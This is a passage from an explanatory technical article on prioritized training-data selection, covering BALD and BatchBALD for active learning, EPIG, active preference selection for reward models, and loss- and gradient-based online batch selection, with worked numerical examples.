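# Prioritized sampling of training data: BatchBALD, automated curricula and prioritized experience replay

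## What it means to choose training data by expected learning

Prioritized sampling draws a machine-learning system's training data with unequal probabilities, favouring the items the system should learn most from. The usual alternative is uniform sampling, which gives every available item the same chance. Researchers use prioritized sampling in four settings. In active learning, it picks the unlabelled examples that an expert should label next, and BatchBALD is a method that picks them a batch at a time. In ordinary training on labelled data, it picks which examples to train on. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, prioritized experience replay (PER) picks which past experiences to replay. An automated curriculum picks the tasks, environments or prompts the learner practises on. The terms differ between settings, but each method estimates how much the model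 would improve if it trained on a given item now.

### Mini-batches and uniform sampling

A neural network turns an input into a prediction by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ in formulas. A loss function measures how badly the prediction fits one example. For a classifier the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label: near zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. The gradient g of the average loss lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter grows. Training consists of many small steps in the opposite direction:

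θ′ = θ − η·g

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Computing g exactly takes a pass through the whole dataset at every step, which is impractical with millions of examples, according to *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026). Practical algorithms therefore estimate the gradient from a mini-batch, a small random draw of examples, and use that estimate to take the step. If every example is equally likely to enter the mini-batch, the estimate is right on average, because the loss is an average over examples and its gradient is the average of their gradients. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses the standard statistical term for such an estimate, unbiased. The estimate is still noisy, though less so for larger mini-batches. *Distributed Learning Systems with First-order Methods* (2021) shows that with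 B examples its expected squared error is at most σ²/B, where σ² bounds the variance of a single example's gradient.

Uniform sampling is the default because it requires no knowledge of the data and very little computation, and it trains the model to minimize the average loss that the designer chose. Most practitioners implement it by shuffling the dataset, working through it in order and shuffling again.

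The uniform estimate is right on average, but it is not necessarily the most accurate. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model in which every example's gradient carries the same signal plus its own amount of noise. They proved that the best half of a batch gives a more accurate step than the whole batch when their index of how much the noise varies between examples exceeds 2. On real batches from language model fine-tuning, the index was between 2 and 6. Choosing examples can therefore improve the step, provided that the selection method can identify the best half.

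### The ideal criterion and why nobody computes it

Let L(θ) be the average loss on the target distribution, meaning the data on which the model should eventually do well. The value U of a candidate item z is the expected fall in that loss after a training step on z:

U(z) = L(θ) − E[L(θ′ after a step on z)]

The expectation E averages over whatever is unknown beforehand, such as a label that an expert has yet to supply. Nobody can observe the whole target distribution, so a holdout set (examples kept out of training) takes its place. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) starts from this criterion. In reinforcement learning, *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes a closely related one, "expected learning progress", which is the amount that a learner in its current state can gain from an experience.

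A toy calculation shows how the criterion behaves. The model has a single parameter, θ = 2, and predicts that value for every example. The loss is the squared error, the learning rate is 0.1, and the holdout set contains the numbers 4 and 6, so the holdout loss is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. Three candidates are available for the next step.

| Candidate | Loss on the candidate | θ after the step | Holdout loss after the step | Value U |
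|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 2.8 | 5.84 | 4.16 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.00 | 0 |
| −6 (a 6 with the wrong sign) | 64 | 0.4 | 22.16 | −12.16 |

The model already predicts the 2 perfectly, so a training step on it changes nothing. The recording error has by far the highest loss, so a rule that picks the example with the highest loss would choose it, even though training on it more than doubles the holdout loss.

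With one parameter, the table takes a minute to fill in. With a real network, each row requires a trial gradient step and a pass through the holdout set. Choosing one item from 1,000 candidates with 10,000 holdout examples therefore takes 1,000 trial steps and ten million loss evaluations, and every value is out of date once the real step changes the parameters. Choosing a set is even harder, because two near-duplicates are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 items from 100.

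Every practical method therefore computes a substitute for the true value. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, stay close to the ideal. They run the trial step for a small sample of documents, record the change in loss on reference data, and train a small second model to predict that change for the rest of the corpus. They also assume that the values of separate documents add up. Replacing the trial step with a first-order approximation takes less computation. The fall in target loss is then estimated as the learning rate times the inner product of the gradients of the target loss and the candidate's loss, so an item is useful when its gradient points the same way as the target's. For the candidate 6 in the table, this gives 0.1 × (−6) × (−8) = 4.8, against a true value of 4.16. According to *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026),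 GREATS, a 2024 selection method for language models, builds on this kind of approximation. Chen and colleagues list cruder substitutes: the example's own loss, the length of its gradient, and the gap between its loss under the current model and under a reference model.

Another weakness of the criterion, which more computation can't fix, is that it is ideal only for the next training step. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, considered scoring each training task by how much it reduces the loss on a hard final task. They noted that this measure has high variance, and that early in training the model cannot yet improve on the final task, whatever it trains on. It should learn easier tasks first, but the score gives those tasks no credit for preparing the model.

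### Five parts that the methods share

Each method has a pool of candidates and a score that estimates how much training on a candidate would help, though the methods use different stand-ins for that benefit. The pool may be unlabelled images, a large random batch of labelled examples, a store of past experiences, or a list of tasks.

A sampling rule then uses the scores to choose items. The simplest rule picks the highest-scoring items, as Mindermann and colleagues do within each large batch. Schaul and colleagues instead draw at random, with probabilities that rise with the score and never reach zero. They found that always picking the top scores was fragile in their setting because it concentrates on a small part of the stored data, is sensitive to noise spikes, and may leave an item with a low first score unused for a very long time. Graves and colleagues reduce the same risk of neglecting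 items by making a small share of their draws uniformly from all tasks.

Sampling some items more often than others changes the average that the gradient estimates. An importance weight can correct this by shrinking the updates of over-sampled items, so an item sampled four times as often as under uniform sampling gets a quarter of the weight. Not every method includes this correction. For example, the algorithm of Mindermann and colleagues takes an ordinary gradient step on the selected examples.

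The last part is a rule for refreshing scores, which go stale as the model learns. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes how scores from the start of training gradually stop correlating with the actual fall in loss. The remedy depends on how much compute a score takes. Mindermann and colleagues recompute the current loss for each new large batch, Yu and colleagues rescore their corpus every 10,000 steps, and Schaul and colleagues update an item's score only when that item is replayed.

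### What is scarce in each setting

The settings differ mainly in which resource the designer is trying to save. In active learning, that resource is labelling effort. Unlabelled scans may be plentiful while a radiologist's time is scarce, so a method can reasonably use heavy computation to score each candidate. The score cannot use the candidate's label because it does not exist yet.

When the labels already exist, computation is usually the bottleneck. Mindermann and colleagues consider web data, which is so abundant that large models often finish training before completing half a pass through it. Such a model can skip most of the examples it sees without losing anything, as long as scoring an example takes much less computation than training on it. The same holds for the tasks that Graves and colleagues use, some of which a program can generate without limit. They divide the measured progress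 by the time taken to process a sample, so the score measures learning per unit of computation.

In reinforcement learning, interaction with an environment is often the scarce resource, because robots wear out and simulators take time to run. Replaying stored experience reduces the interaction needed but uses more computation and memory, which Schaul and colleagues note are often cheaper. An automated curriculum saves interaction by choosing which tasks the learner attempts next.

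### Terms from reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. Each such step (state, action, reward, next state) is called a transition. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. A value estimate V(s) is the agent's current prediction of the return from state s. Some algorithms keep a separate estimate for each action in the state.

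Each transition offers a check on these predictions. The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the estimate for a state with the reward plus the discounted estimate one step later:

δ = r + γ·V(next state) − V(state)

Suppose the agent values its present state at 5, receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state it values at 6. With γ = 0.9, the TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. The step went better than predicted, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the agent raises its estimate from 5 to 5.14.

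An agent that discards each transition after one update wastes rare experiences and learns from long runs of near-identical ones. A replay buffer, which stores past transitions, addresses both problems. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learnt to play Atari games from the screen image, kept its latest million transitions, sampled them uniformly and used each about eight times.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

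A high loss or a large TD error can mean that the model has something left to learn, or that the outcome is random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same two possible answers. The first is whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails. Even a perfect model of the coin can only give probabilities. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise in the data and learning can't remove it. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also put the odds at even, but they could find the answer in a dictionary. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data could remove it.

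A selection method should favor data with high epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty, but simple scores don't separate the two. Suppose a game ends with a reward of 0 or 2, with equal probability. The correct value estimate for the last state is 1, but even with that estimate the TD error is +1 or −1 on every visit. A score based on the size of the error therefore keeps sending the agent back to a state it has nothing left to learn about.

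The line between noise and ignorance depends on what the data describe. Two classes that overlap when the data record one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, also disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce. In Young's construction, every training example has input 0, where labels are coin flips, while at input 1 the label always equals one hidden bit. The uncertainty about input 1 is pure ignorance, and a single observation there would remove it, but no amount of data at input 0 reduces it. A selection method can therefore remove only the uncertainty that examples in its pool give information about.

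### Early history

The idea of scoring data by what it would teach predates practical neural networks. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley used Claude Shannon's information theory to measure how much an experiment can be expected to reveal about unknown parameters when the goal is knowledge rather than a decision. David MacKay brought the approach to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), which derives three criteria for choosing the next measurement, depending on what the learner wants information about. MacKay identified their likely weak point as the assumption that the true explanation is among the hypotheses under consideration. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith et al., 2023) later pointed out that data can be informative about a model's parameters without improving its predictions on the inputs that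 matter, which is the improvement an ideal criterion would measure.

Jürgen Schmidhuber came to the problem from reinforcement learning. An earlier design of his rewarded an agent for visiting situations that its model of the world predicted badly, but in a partly random world such an agent keeps returning to the random parts. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) instead rewarded the expected improvement in the model's predictions, which researchers now call learning progress. He tested this in an artificial world of 100 states, some random and some predictable. Prediction error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the agent soon stopped seeking out the random states. Schmidhuber already noted that the same principle could be used to select training examples in any kind of learning system.

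## Choosing which examples to label: BALD and BatchBALD

### The active learning loop

Active learning starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and a small labelled set. In each round, the designer trains a model on the labelled set and uses an acquisition function to score every example in the pool. An expert labels the examples with the best scores, and the designer moves them to the labelled set for the next round. The rounds end when the labelling budget runs out or the model is accurate enough.

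Most research papers use a dataset that already has labels instead of asking a real expert. They hide the labels and reveal each one only when the method selects that example. They usually plot test accuracy against the number of labels, next to the same curve for examples chosen uniformly at random.

The simplest acquisition functions select the examples the model is least sure about. This wastes labels on noisy examples, such as images too blurred for anyone to read. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) introduced Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), a score that excludes uncertainty caused by noise.

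### Entropy, mutual information and the BALD score

BALD measures uncertainty as entropy. For a label y with probabilities p(y), the entropy in bits is

H[y] = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. The mutual information between two unknowns is the average amount by which learning one of them reduces the entropy of the other:

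I(a; b) = H[a] − H[a | b] = H[b] − H[b | a]

It is the same in both directions, and it is zero when the two are independent.

A Bayesian model does not settle on a single value for its parameters θ. It keeps a probability distribution over them, called the posterior, which narrows as labelled data D come in. The most informative input x is then the one whose label would narrow the posterior most, averaged over the labels it might turn out to have:

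H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | x, y, D]

This is hard to compute directly. The entropy of a distribution over many parameters is usually intractable, and the formula needs a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate. With 10,000 candidates and 10 classes, that means 100,000 updates. Houlsby and colleagues noticed that the expression is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, so they could turn it round:

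BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

Both entropies now concern a single label, and the same posterior can be used for every example in the pool. The first term is the entropy of the model's prediction after averaging over all plausible parameter settings. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the true parameters were known, which is the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part, which is large when different parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions. This conflict is the "disagreement" in BALD's name.

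### Dropout as a source of parameter samples

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a neural network of realistic size, but the BALD formula only needs samples from it, which dropout can supply. Dropout ordinarily switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting, and the full network then makes the predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, continues the random switching at prediction time. Each random pattern, or mask, produces a slightly different network, and the method treats k such networks as samples from the posterior. The BALD score is then the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

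The samples can also come from an ensemble, meaning several networks trained from different random starting points. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) used both methods and treated them as two versions of the same approximation. An ensemble takes more computation because each network must be trained separately, but its probabilities tend to be more reliable.

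### A worked example with four parameter samples

Suppose the model has four equally likely parameter samples and the label is either 0 or 1. The pool contains four points, including A and its duplicate A′.

| Point | Probability of label 1 under each sample | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A′ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
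| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

BALD can tell the points apart, but a score based on overall uncertainty can't, because the average prediction is 0.5 for every point. All four samples predict 0.5 for B, so its label would teach the model nothing. A's label would rule out two samples. C's label would also favour two samples over the other two, but less conclusively.

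Now suppose the expert labels two points per round. Retraining a deep network after every label takes too long, so the common practice was to label a batch of the points with the highest BALD scores. This is the same as choosing the batch whose scores have the highest sum. The sum is 2 bits for {A, A′} and 1.53 bits for {A, C}, so the expert would label the same thing twice.

The sum is wrong because the labels of A and A′ always match, so it counts the same information twice. Their joint entropy is 1 bit and there is no noise to subtract, so the pair carries only 1 bit about the parameters. Four equally likely samples contain 2 bits of uncertainty, so a score of 2 would mean that the two labels reveal which sample is right.

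For {A, C}, the joint probability of a pair of labels is the product of their probabilities under each sample, averaged over the four samples. The probability that both labels are 1 is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and each of the other three combinations also has probability 0.25. The joint entropy is therefore 2 bits. Subtracting the 0.47 bits of noise in C leaves 1.53 bits, so {A, C} is the better batch by a wide margin.

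### The BatchBALD objective and its greedy algorithm

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum with this joint score. For a batch of b points, it is

I(y₁, …, y_b; θ) = H[y₁, …, y_b] − E_θ H[y₁, …, y_b | θ]

where everything also depends on the inputs and on the data so far. For a single point it equals the BALD score, and for larger batches it is never higher than the sum of the BALD scores.

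Scoring every possible batch would take too much computation, so the algorithm builds one greedily. Starting from an empty batch, it computes the joint score of the current batch plus each remaining point, adds the point that gives the highest score, and repeats until the batch has b points. In the example, it first picks A (or A′, which ties). The duplicate would then add nothing and C would add 0.53 bits, so it picks C next.

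Greedy selection can go wrong when items are valuable only in combination. The joint score limits this risk because it is submodular, meaning a point never adds more to a batch than it would to a smaller part of that batch. The score is submodular because the joint entropy of two labels is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and once the parameters are fixed, the labels are independent, so their entropies add exactly. Two points together therefore never add more information than the sum of what each would add alone.

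Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher used this property to prove in 1978 that the greedy batch reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Let M be the best possible score, and let the gap be the difference between M and the score of the batch so far. Adding all b points of the best batch would close the gap. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes at least 1/b of it. The greedy algorithm picks a point at least that good, so each step leaves at most (1 − 1/b) of the gap. After b steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/b)^b of M, which is always less than M/e, or about 37% of M. The guarantee does not extend to the accuracy of the retrained model, and it assumes that the algorithm can compute the score exactly.

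### What the joint entropy costs

The second term of the score is easy to compute because it is a sum over separate points. The joint entropy in the first term needs the probability of every combination of labels, and ten points with ten classes have ten billion combinations. To reduce the work, Kirsch and colleagues stored the probabilities for the points already in the batch, so that testing a new candidate takes one matrix multiplication. They also enumerated all combinations only for roughly the first four points, then estimated the entropy from 10,000 randomly drawn combinations. The dropout masks have to stay the same for all points, because otherwise the method could not detect that two labels depend on each other.

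BatchBALD is still slow. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) timed the selection step on a pool of 10,000 points with 10 classes in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*. BatchBALD took 566 seconds to choose 10 points and more than eight hours to choose 500. Choosing the points with the highest BALD scores took 0.2 seconds in both cases. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much a label costs and how long retraining takes.

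### The 2019 experiments

The 2019 paper tested BatchBALD on four image datasets and reported the median of six runs. The network was retrained from scratch after each new batch of labels.

The first test used Repeated MNIST to isolate the problem of duplicates. This dataset contains three copies of each training image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with a little random noise added. The runs started with 20 labelled images and added 10 per round. BatchBALD performed well despite the copies, but BALD did worse than random selection, and adding more copies made it worse still.

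Ordinary MNIST has no artificial copies, but labeling similar images still gives the model overlapping information. With 10 labels per round, BatchBALD reached 90% accuracy after 90 labels and 95% after a median of 200, compared with 120 and 250 for BALD. BALD's results got much worse as the batch size grew from 1 to 40, while BatchBALD's dropped only slightly at 40. At a batch size of 10, BatchBALD came close to the results of BALD with retraining after every label, and took far less total time.

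EMNIST adds handwritten letters, for 47 classes in total. The runs started with no labels and added 5 per round. BatchBALD beat random selection, but BALD did not. The examples BALD selected were spread unevenly across the classes, with some hardly represented.

CINIC-10 was the most realistic test. It contains 270,000 colour images from two sources, and the network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection. BatchBALD outperformed BALD only after 500 labels. It reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, 12% fewer than the 1,330 BALD needed. On MNIST, it needed 20% fewer labels to reach 95% accuracy. The gain depends on how much redundancy the pool contains, and Repeated MNIST was designed to be highly redundant.

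### Noise, large batches and unbalanced test sets

BatchBALD's scores are noisy because dropout only approximates the posterior and the joint entropy is estimated from sampled combinations. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *PowerEvaluationBALD*, reported that the estimates deteriorate quickly as the batch grows, so the algorithm picks the later points more or less at random. This suggests adding randomness on purpose, which takes much less computation than BatchBALD.

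PowerBALD computes only the individual BALD scores and then draws the batch at random without replacement, with

p(x) ∝ BALD(x)^β

Setting β = 0 gives uniform sampling, and a very large β selects the examples with the top scores. In the worked example, A is about twice as likely as C to be drawn first when β = 1, and about 160 times as likely when β = 8. Schaul and colleagues use a rule of the same form to choose which experiences to replay.

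The 2021 experiments of Kirsch and colleagues help explain why randomness works. The researchers trained a network on MNIST one label at a time and tracked how the BALD ranking of the images changed. After about 50 new labels, the ranking of the images that had started in the top 1% had begun to reverse, because the network had learnt from similar ones. A score therefore only roughly predicts how useful a point will be once the rest of the batch is labelled. Scores also become outdated faster early in training. When the researchers froze them at 20 labels, selection performed as well as step-by-step BALD only until about 40 labels. Scores frozen at 120 labels were still good enough to choose the next 50.

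On Repeated MNIST, PowerBALD was almost as good as BatchBALD with β = 1 and better with β tuned to 8, although tuning β requires labels that a real project may not have. On a set of 500,000 traffic-camera images, with batches of 100, PowerBALD did slightly better than BALD and much better than uniform sampling. Randomness also helped with entropy, a score that doesn't distinguish noisy images from ones the model hasn't learned yet. In another test, some images showed characters partly hidden behind random shapes. Selecting the images with the highest entropy favored these unreadable ones, and sampling in proportion to entropy largely fixed the problem. However, PowerBALD doesn't check whether points overlap, so a batch can still contain duplicates.

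Rubashevskii and colleagues kept an explicit check for overlap but simplified it. The summed BALD scores exceed the joint score by exactly the information that the labels share with one another. Large BatchBALD estimates this overlap from pairs alone, by subtracting the mutual information between each pair of labels from the summed BALD scores. For A and A′ this gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is correct. For three copies of A it gives 3 − 3 = 0, although the true value is 1, so the method penalizes groups of similar points too heavily.

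Large BatchBALD took 18 seconds to choose 10 images from a pool of about 50,000, compared with 269 seconds for BatchBALD and 5 for BALD. For 20 images, the times were 20, 839 and 5 seconds. Large BatchBALD's running time hardly depends on the batch size, but it grows with the square of the pool size. The method beat BALD on most of the image and text datasets, most clearly on a version of the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset that contained each image four times. The best results generally came from randomized versions, either PowerBALD or the same power rule applied to the Large BatchBALD scores. On MNIST, both outperformed BatchBALD, so in practice avoiding near-identical picks seems to matter more than computing the exact joint score.

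Estimating the BALD or BatchBALD score more accurately does not help when the test set is unbalanced, because both scores weight all information about the parameters equally. If 95% of future inputs belong to one class, a label that clarifies a rare class still counts as much as one that clarifies the common class. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that both methods work poorly on unbalanced test sets.

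### Scoring predictions instead of parameters

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* proposes to change what the score measures. Its expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, is the mutual information between the candidate's label y and the label y* of a random input x* from the target distribution:

EPIG(x) = E_x* I(y; y* | x, x*)

In the worked example, suppose that all future inputs resemble C, whose label probabilities are 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 under the four samples. The labels of A and C are independent, so A has an EPIG score of 0 despite its maximum BALD score. The labels of C and another input like it share 0.32 bits of information, so EPIG selects C.

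This matters most in large, messy pools. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, by Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, compares BALD and EPIG on a two-dimensional classification problem with a budget of 50 labels. BALD tended to select points at the extreme edges of the input space, where the model's epistemic uncertainty is highest and almost no future inputs fall. Its accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more of these points, and with 100,000 candidates it did far worse than random selection. EPIG did not have this problem.

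They then built three versions of MNIST, each with a limit of 300 labels. The first was the usual balanced dataset. In the second, half of the digit classes were ten times rarer in the pool than the other half, while the test set stayed balanced. In the third, the task was only to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG beat both BALD and random selection in all three, and its lead over BALD was largest in the third, where most of the pool was irrelevant. It kept its advantage even when the researchers drew the target inputs from the pool, as a project would have to do if it had no separate sample of future inputs.

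EPIG takes more computation than BALD for classification because it compares each candidate with many target inputs. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG does not account for whether a label would help set the model's hyperparameters, such as the assumed smoothness of the function.

A recent extension removes the retraining step. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that take the labelled rows of a table as input and predict the label of a new row without retraining. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to these models. The method adds a candidate row to the input with each possible label in turn and measures how much the prediction for a target row depends on that label. It needs no dropout samples because the frozen network supplies all the probabilities.

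### Does active learning beat random labelling?

Most of the results so far come from small images of digits and letters, and the advantage does not always carry over to harder tasks. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods, including BALD, on visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than random selection, and some did worse. Starting with more labelled examples did not change this, nor did using a method that selects for diversity.

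To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples in one of the largest datasets, confidence stayed low throughout. The researchers looked at 100 of these hard examples from each of the two large datasets, and all of them belonged to recognizable groups. Some questions required reading text in the picture, which the models could not do. Others needed outside knowledge, had several correct answers or took several steps of reasoning. The researchers call such groups collective outliers. Active learning methods selected many of these examples early on, because the models were unsure about them and further labels did not help.

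They then removed the examples with the lowest combined confidence and variability and ran the selection again. With half the pool removed, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but the filter is not a remedy, because it needs a model trained on all the labels that active learning is meant to make unnecessary. Reducible holdout loss, a score for data that already have labels, filters out unlearnable examples in a similar way and has the same requirement.

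BALD can fail here even though it excludes noise. Its score is based on the assumption that a label will settle the disagreement between parameter samples, but these models lacked the abilities they needed to learn from the label.

*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) tests whether active learning is worthwhile when there are techniques that take less effort. It compares active learning on three image datasets with data augmentation, which creates altered copies of labelled images, and with pretraining on other data or on the unlabelled pool. Each experiment added 500 labels per round and was repeated 20 times, with accuracy averaged over all rounds. Compared with random selection, active learning improved accuracy by 1–4%, while augmentation and pretraining improved it by up to 60%.

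Active learning still helped a little on top of the other techniques. Methods based on uncertainty beat random selection by a statistically significant margin, but the differences between the good methods were negligible. Methods based on diversity alone did not reliably beat random selection. Werner and colleagues therefore recommend active learning only for the last few percentage points of accuracy. They did not test BALD or BatchBALD. They also excluded datasets derived from ImageNet because their pretrained networks had already learnt from it. The CINIC-10 experiment of 2019 had no such safeguard.

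Some of the disagreement between studies comes from weak baselines. According to the review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), the reported accuracy of random selection differs by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. That is several times the gain Werner and colleagues measured, so a comparison with a single run of random selection is weak evidence. The review also reports that active learning often fails to beat random selection when there are very few initial labels, when batches are large, or when the pool differs from the data the model will be used on.

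Whether active learning beats random sampling can also depend on how error is measured. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) reports on a network that predicts missing values in car designs. To explain 96% of the variation in those values, the network needed 15,000 actively chosen labels or 30,000 random ones. Active learning also reached 98%, which random sampling did not do with up to 100,000 labels. But the average absolute error with active learning was 0.063 at its best checkpoint, with about 76,000 labels, compared with 0.050 for 60,000 random labels. Active selection may have reduced the large errors, which have the most effect on explained variation, while increasing many small ones. A training set chosen for its difficulty no longer represents the pool, and the resulting statistical bias can affect both the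 model and any estimate of its quality.

### Choosing human comparisons for reward models

Language model developers face the same labelling problem when they collect human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then use its scores to train the language model. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer 1 depends on the difference between the two rewards:

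P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Houlsby and colleagues applied BALD to preferences in 2011 by treating each pair as one input and the preferred item as its label. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), developers now often use a simpler method, selecting the pairs on which the reward model is least confident. Noise is again a problem, because the predicted preference is 50% both when two answers are equally good and when the model has not learned which is better. A label is informative only in the second case. If the four parameter samples put the reward difference at +2.2, −2.2, +2.2 and −2.2, the preference probabilities are those of point C and the pair's BALD score is 0.53 bits. If all four put it at 0, the pair matches point B and its score is 0.

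Much recent work draws on the statistics of experimental design. A D-optimal design, for example, selects the comparisons that most shrink the volume of the region in which the reward parameters plausibly lie. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a design with a guarantee on how many comparisons it needs, and this guarantee depends on the problem's difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an extension in which the algorithm also chooses the annotator.

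Tests with real people have been less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random selection on simulated control tasks, where each label gives a preference between two recorded sequences of actions. With artificial labels that always favoured the sequence with the higher total reward, the proposed active method matched or beat the other algorithms on most of the 12 tasks, but it failed so badly on two that it did worse on average than the version of itself that selects at random. With labels from crowd workers, no active method beat its random version, and none of the reward models predicted the preferences well. The proposed method assumes a single consistent annotator, but crowd workers may disagree with one another.

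Developers can avoid the cost of human labels by using a language model to judge the pairs, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does to compare selection methods on a large scale. But active selection can amplify the judge's mistakes, according to *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026). For example, a judge might overrate long answers to factual questions and underrate them by the same amount on creative tasks. In a representative sample of comparisons, the two errors may cancel out. If the selection method rates factual questions as more informative and selects mostly those, the first error outweighs the second, and the reward model learns to favour length more than people do.

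## Choosing among labelled examples: loss, gradient norm and reducible holdout loss

### How online batch selection works

When every example already has a label, a selection method can use the label in its score. Online batch selection does this throughout training and makes a new choice at every step. In the version that Mindermann and colleagues use, a typical step goes as follows:

1. Draw a large batch at random, say 320 images, from those not yet seen in the current epoch (one pass through the dataset).
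2. Run the current model on all 320 images and compute their scores.
3. Keep the 32 images with the highest scores.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on those 32 and skip the other 288 until the next epoch.

Training on an image takes a forward pass, which computes the prediction and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as long. The 288 rejected images need only the forward pass, but scoring all 320 images still takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training on 32. A step with selection therefore takes more than four times as much computation as a step on 32 random images. Selection saves computation only if it reduces the number of steps by more than that factor. It can save time more easily, because other machines can do the scoring in parallel.

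### High loss

The simplest score is the loss itself. An example that the model already predicts well hardly changes the parameters, so a step spent on it achieves little. Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, ranked all N training examples by their last known loss and drew the example at rank i with probability

p_i ∝ s^(−i/N)

The selection pressure s is the ratio of the highest selection probability to the lowest. With s = 100, the example in the middle of the ranking is a tenth as likely to be drawn as the one at the top.

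On MNIST, this made training about five times faster, or three times faster when the researchers tuned the settings of both versions. With s = 100 million, the loss fell even faster for ten epochs but then stopped falling, and training could diverge. Recomputing all the losses every second epoch largely fixed this by keeping the ranking more up to date. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the method did no better than ordinary shuffling.

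Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, avoided outdated losses by running a forward pass on every example just before deciding whether to use it. Their method, Selective-Backprop, keeps an example with probability

P = (percentile of its loss among recent losses)^β

With β = 2, an example with a median loss has a 25% chance of selection, and one at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance. The model trains on the selected examples once they fill a batch. On three image datasets, Selective-Backprop reached target error rates up to 3.5 times faster than standard training. Computing the update from only the tenth of examples with the highest losses left the sign of more than 80% of the gradient's components unchanged.

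### Gradient norm

An example's gradient norm, the length of its gradient, measures more directly than its loss how far the example would move the parameters. Computing it exactly requires a separate gradient for each candidate. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2018) derives an upper bound that needs only a forward pass and is proportional to the length of the gradient at the network's output. For a standard classifier, this output gradient is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the given label. With two classes, its length is √2·(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the label.

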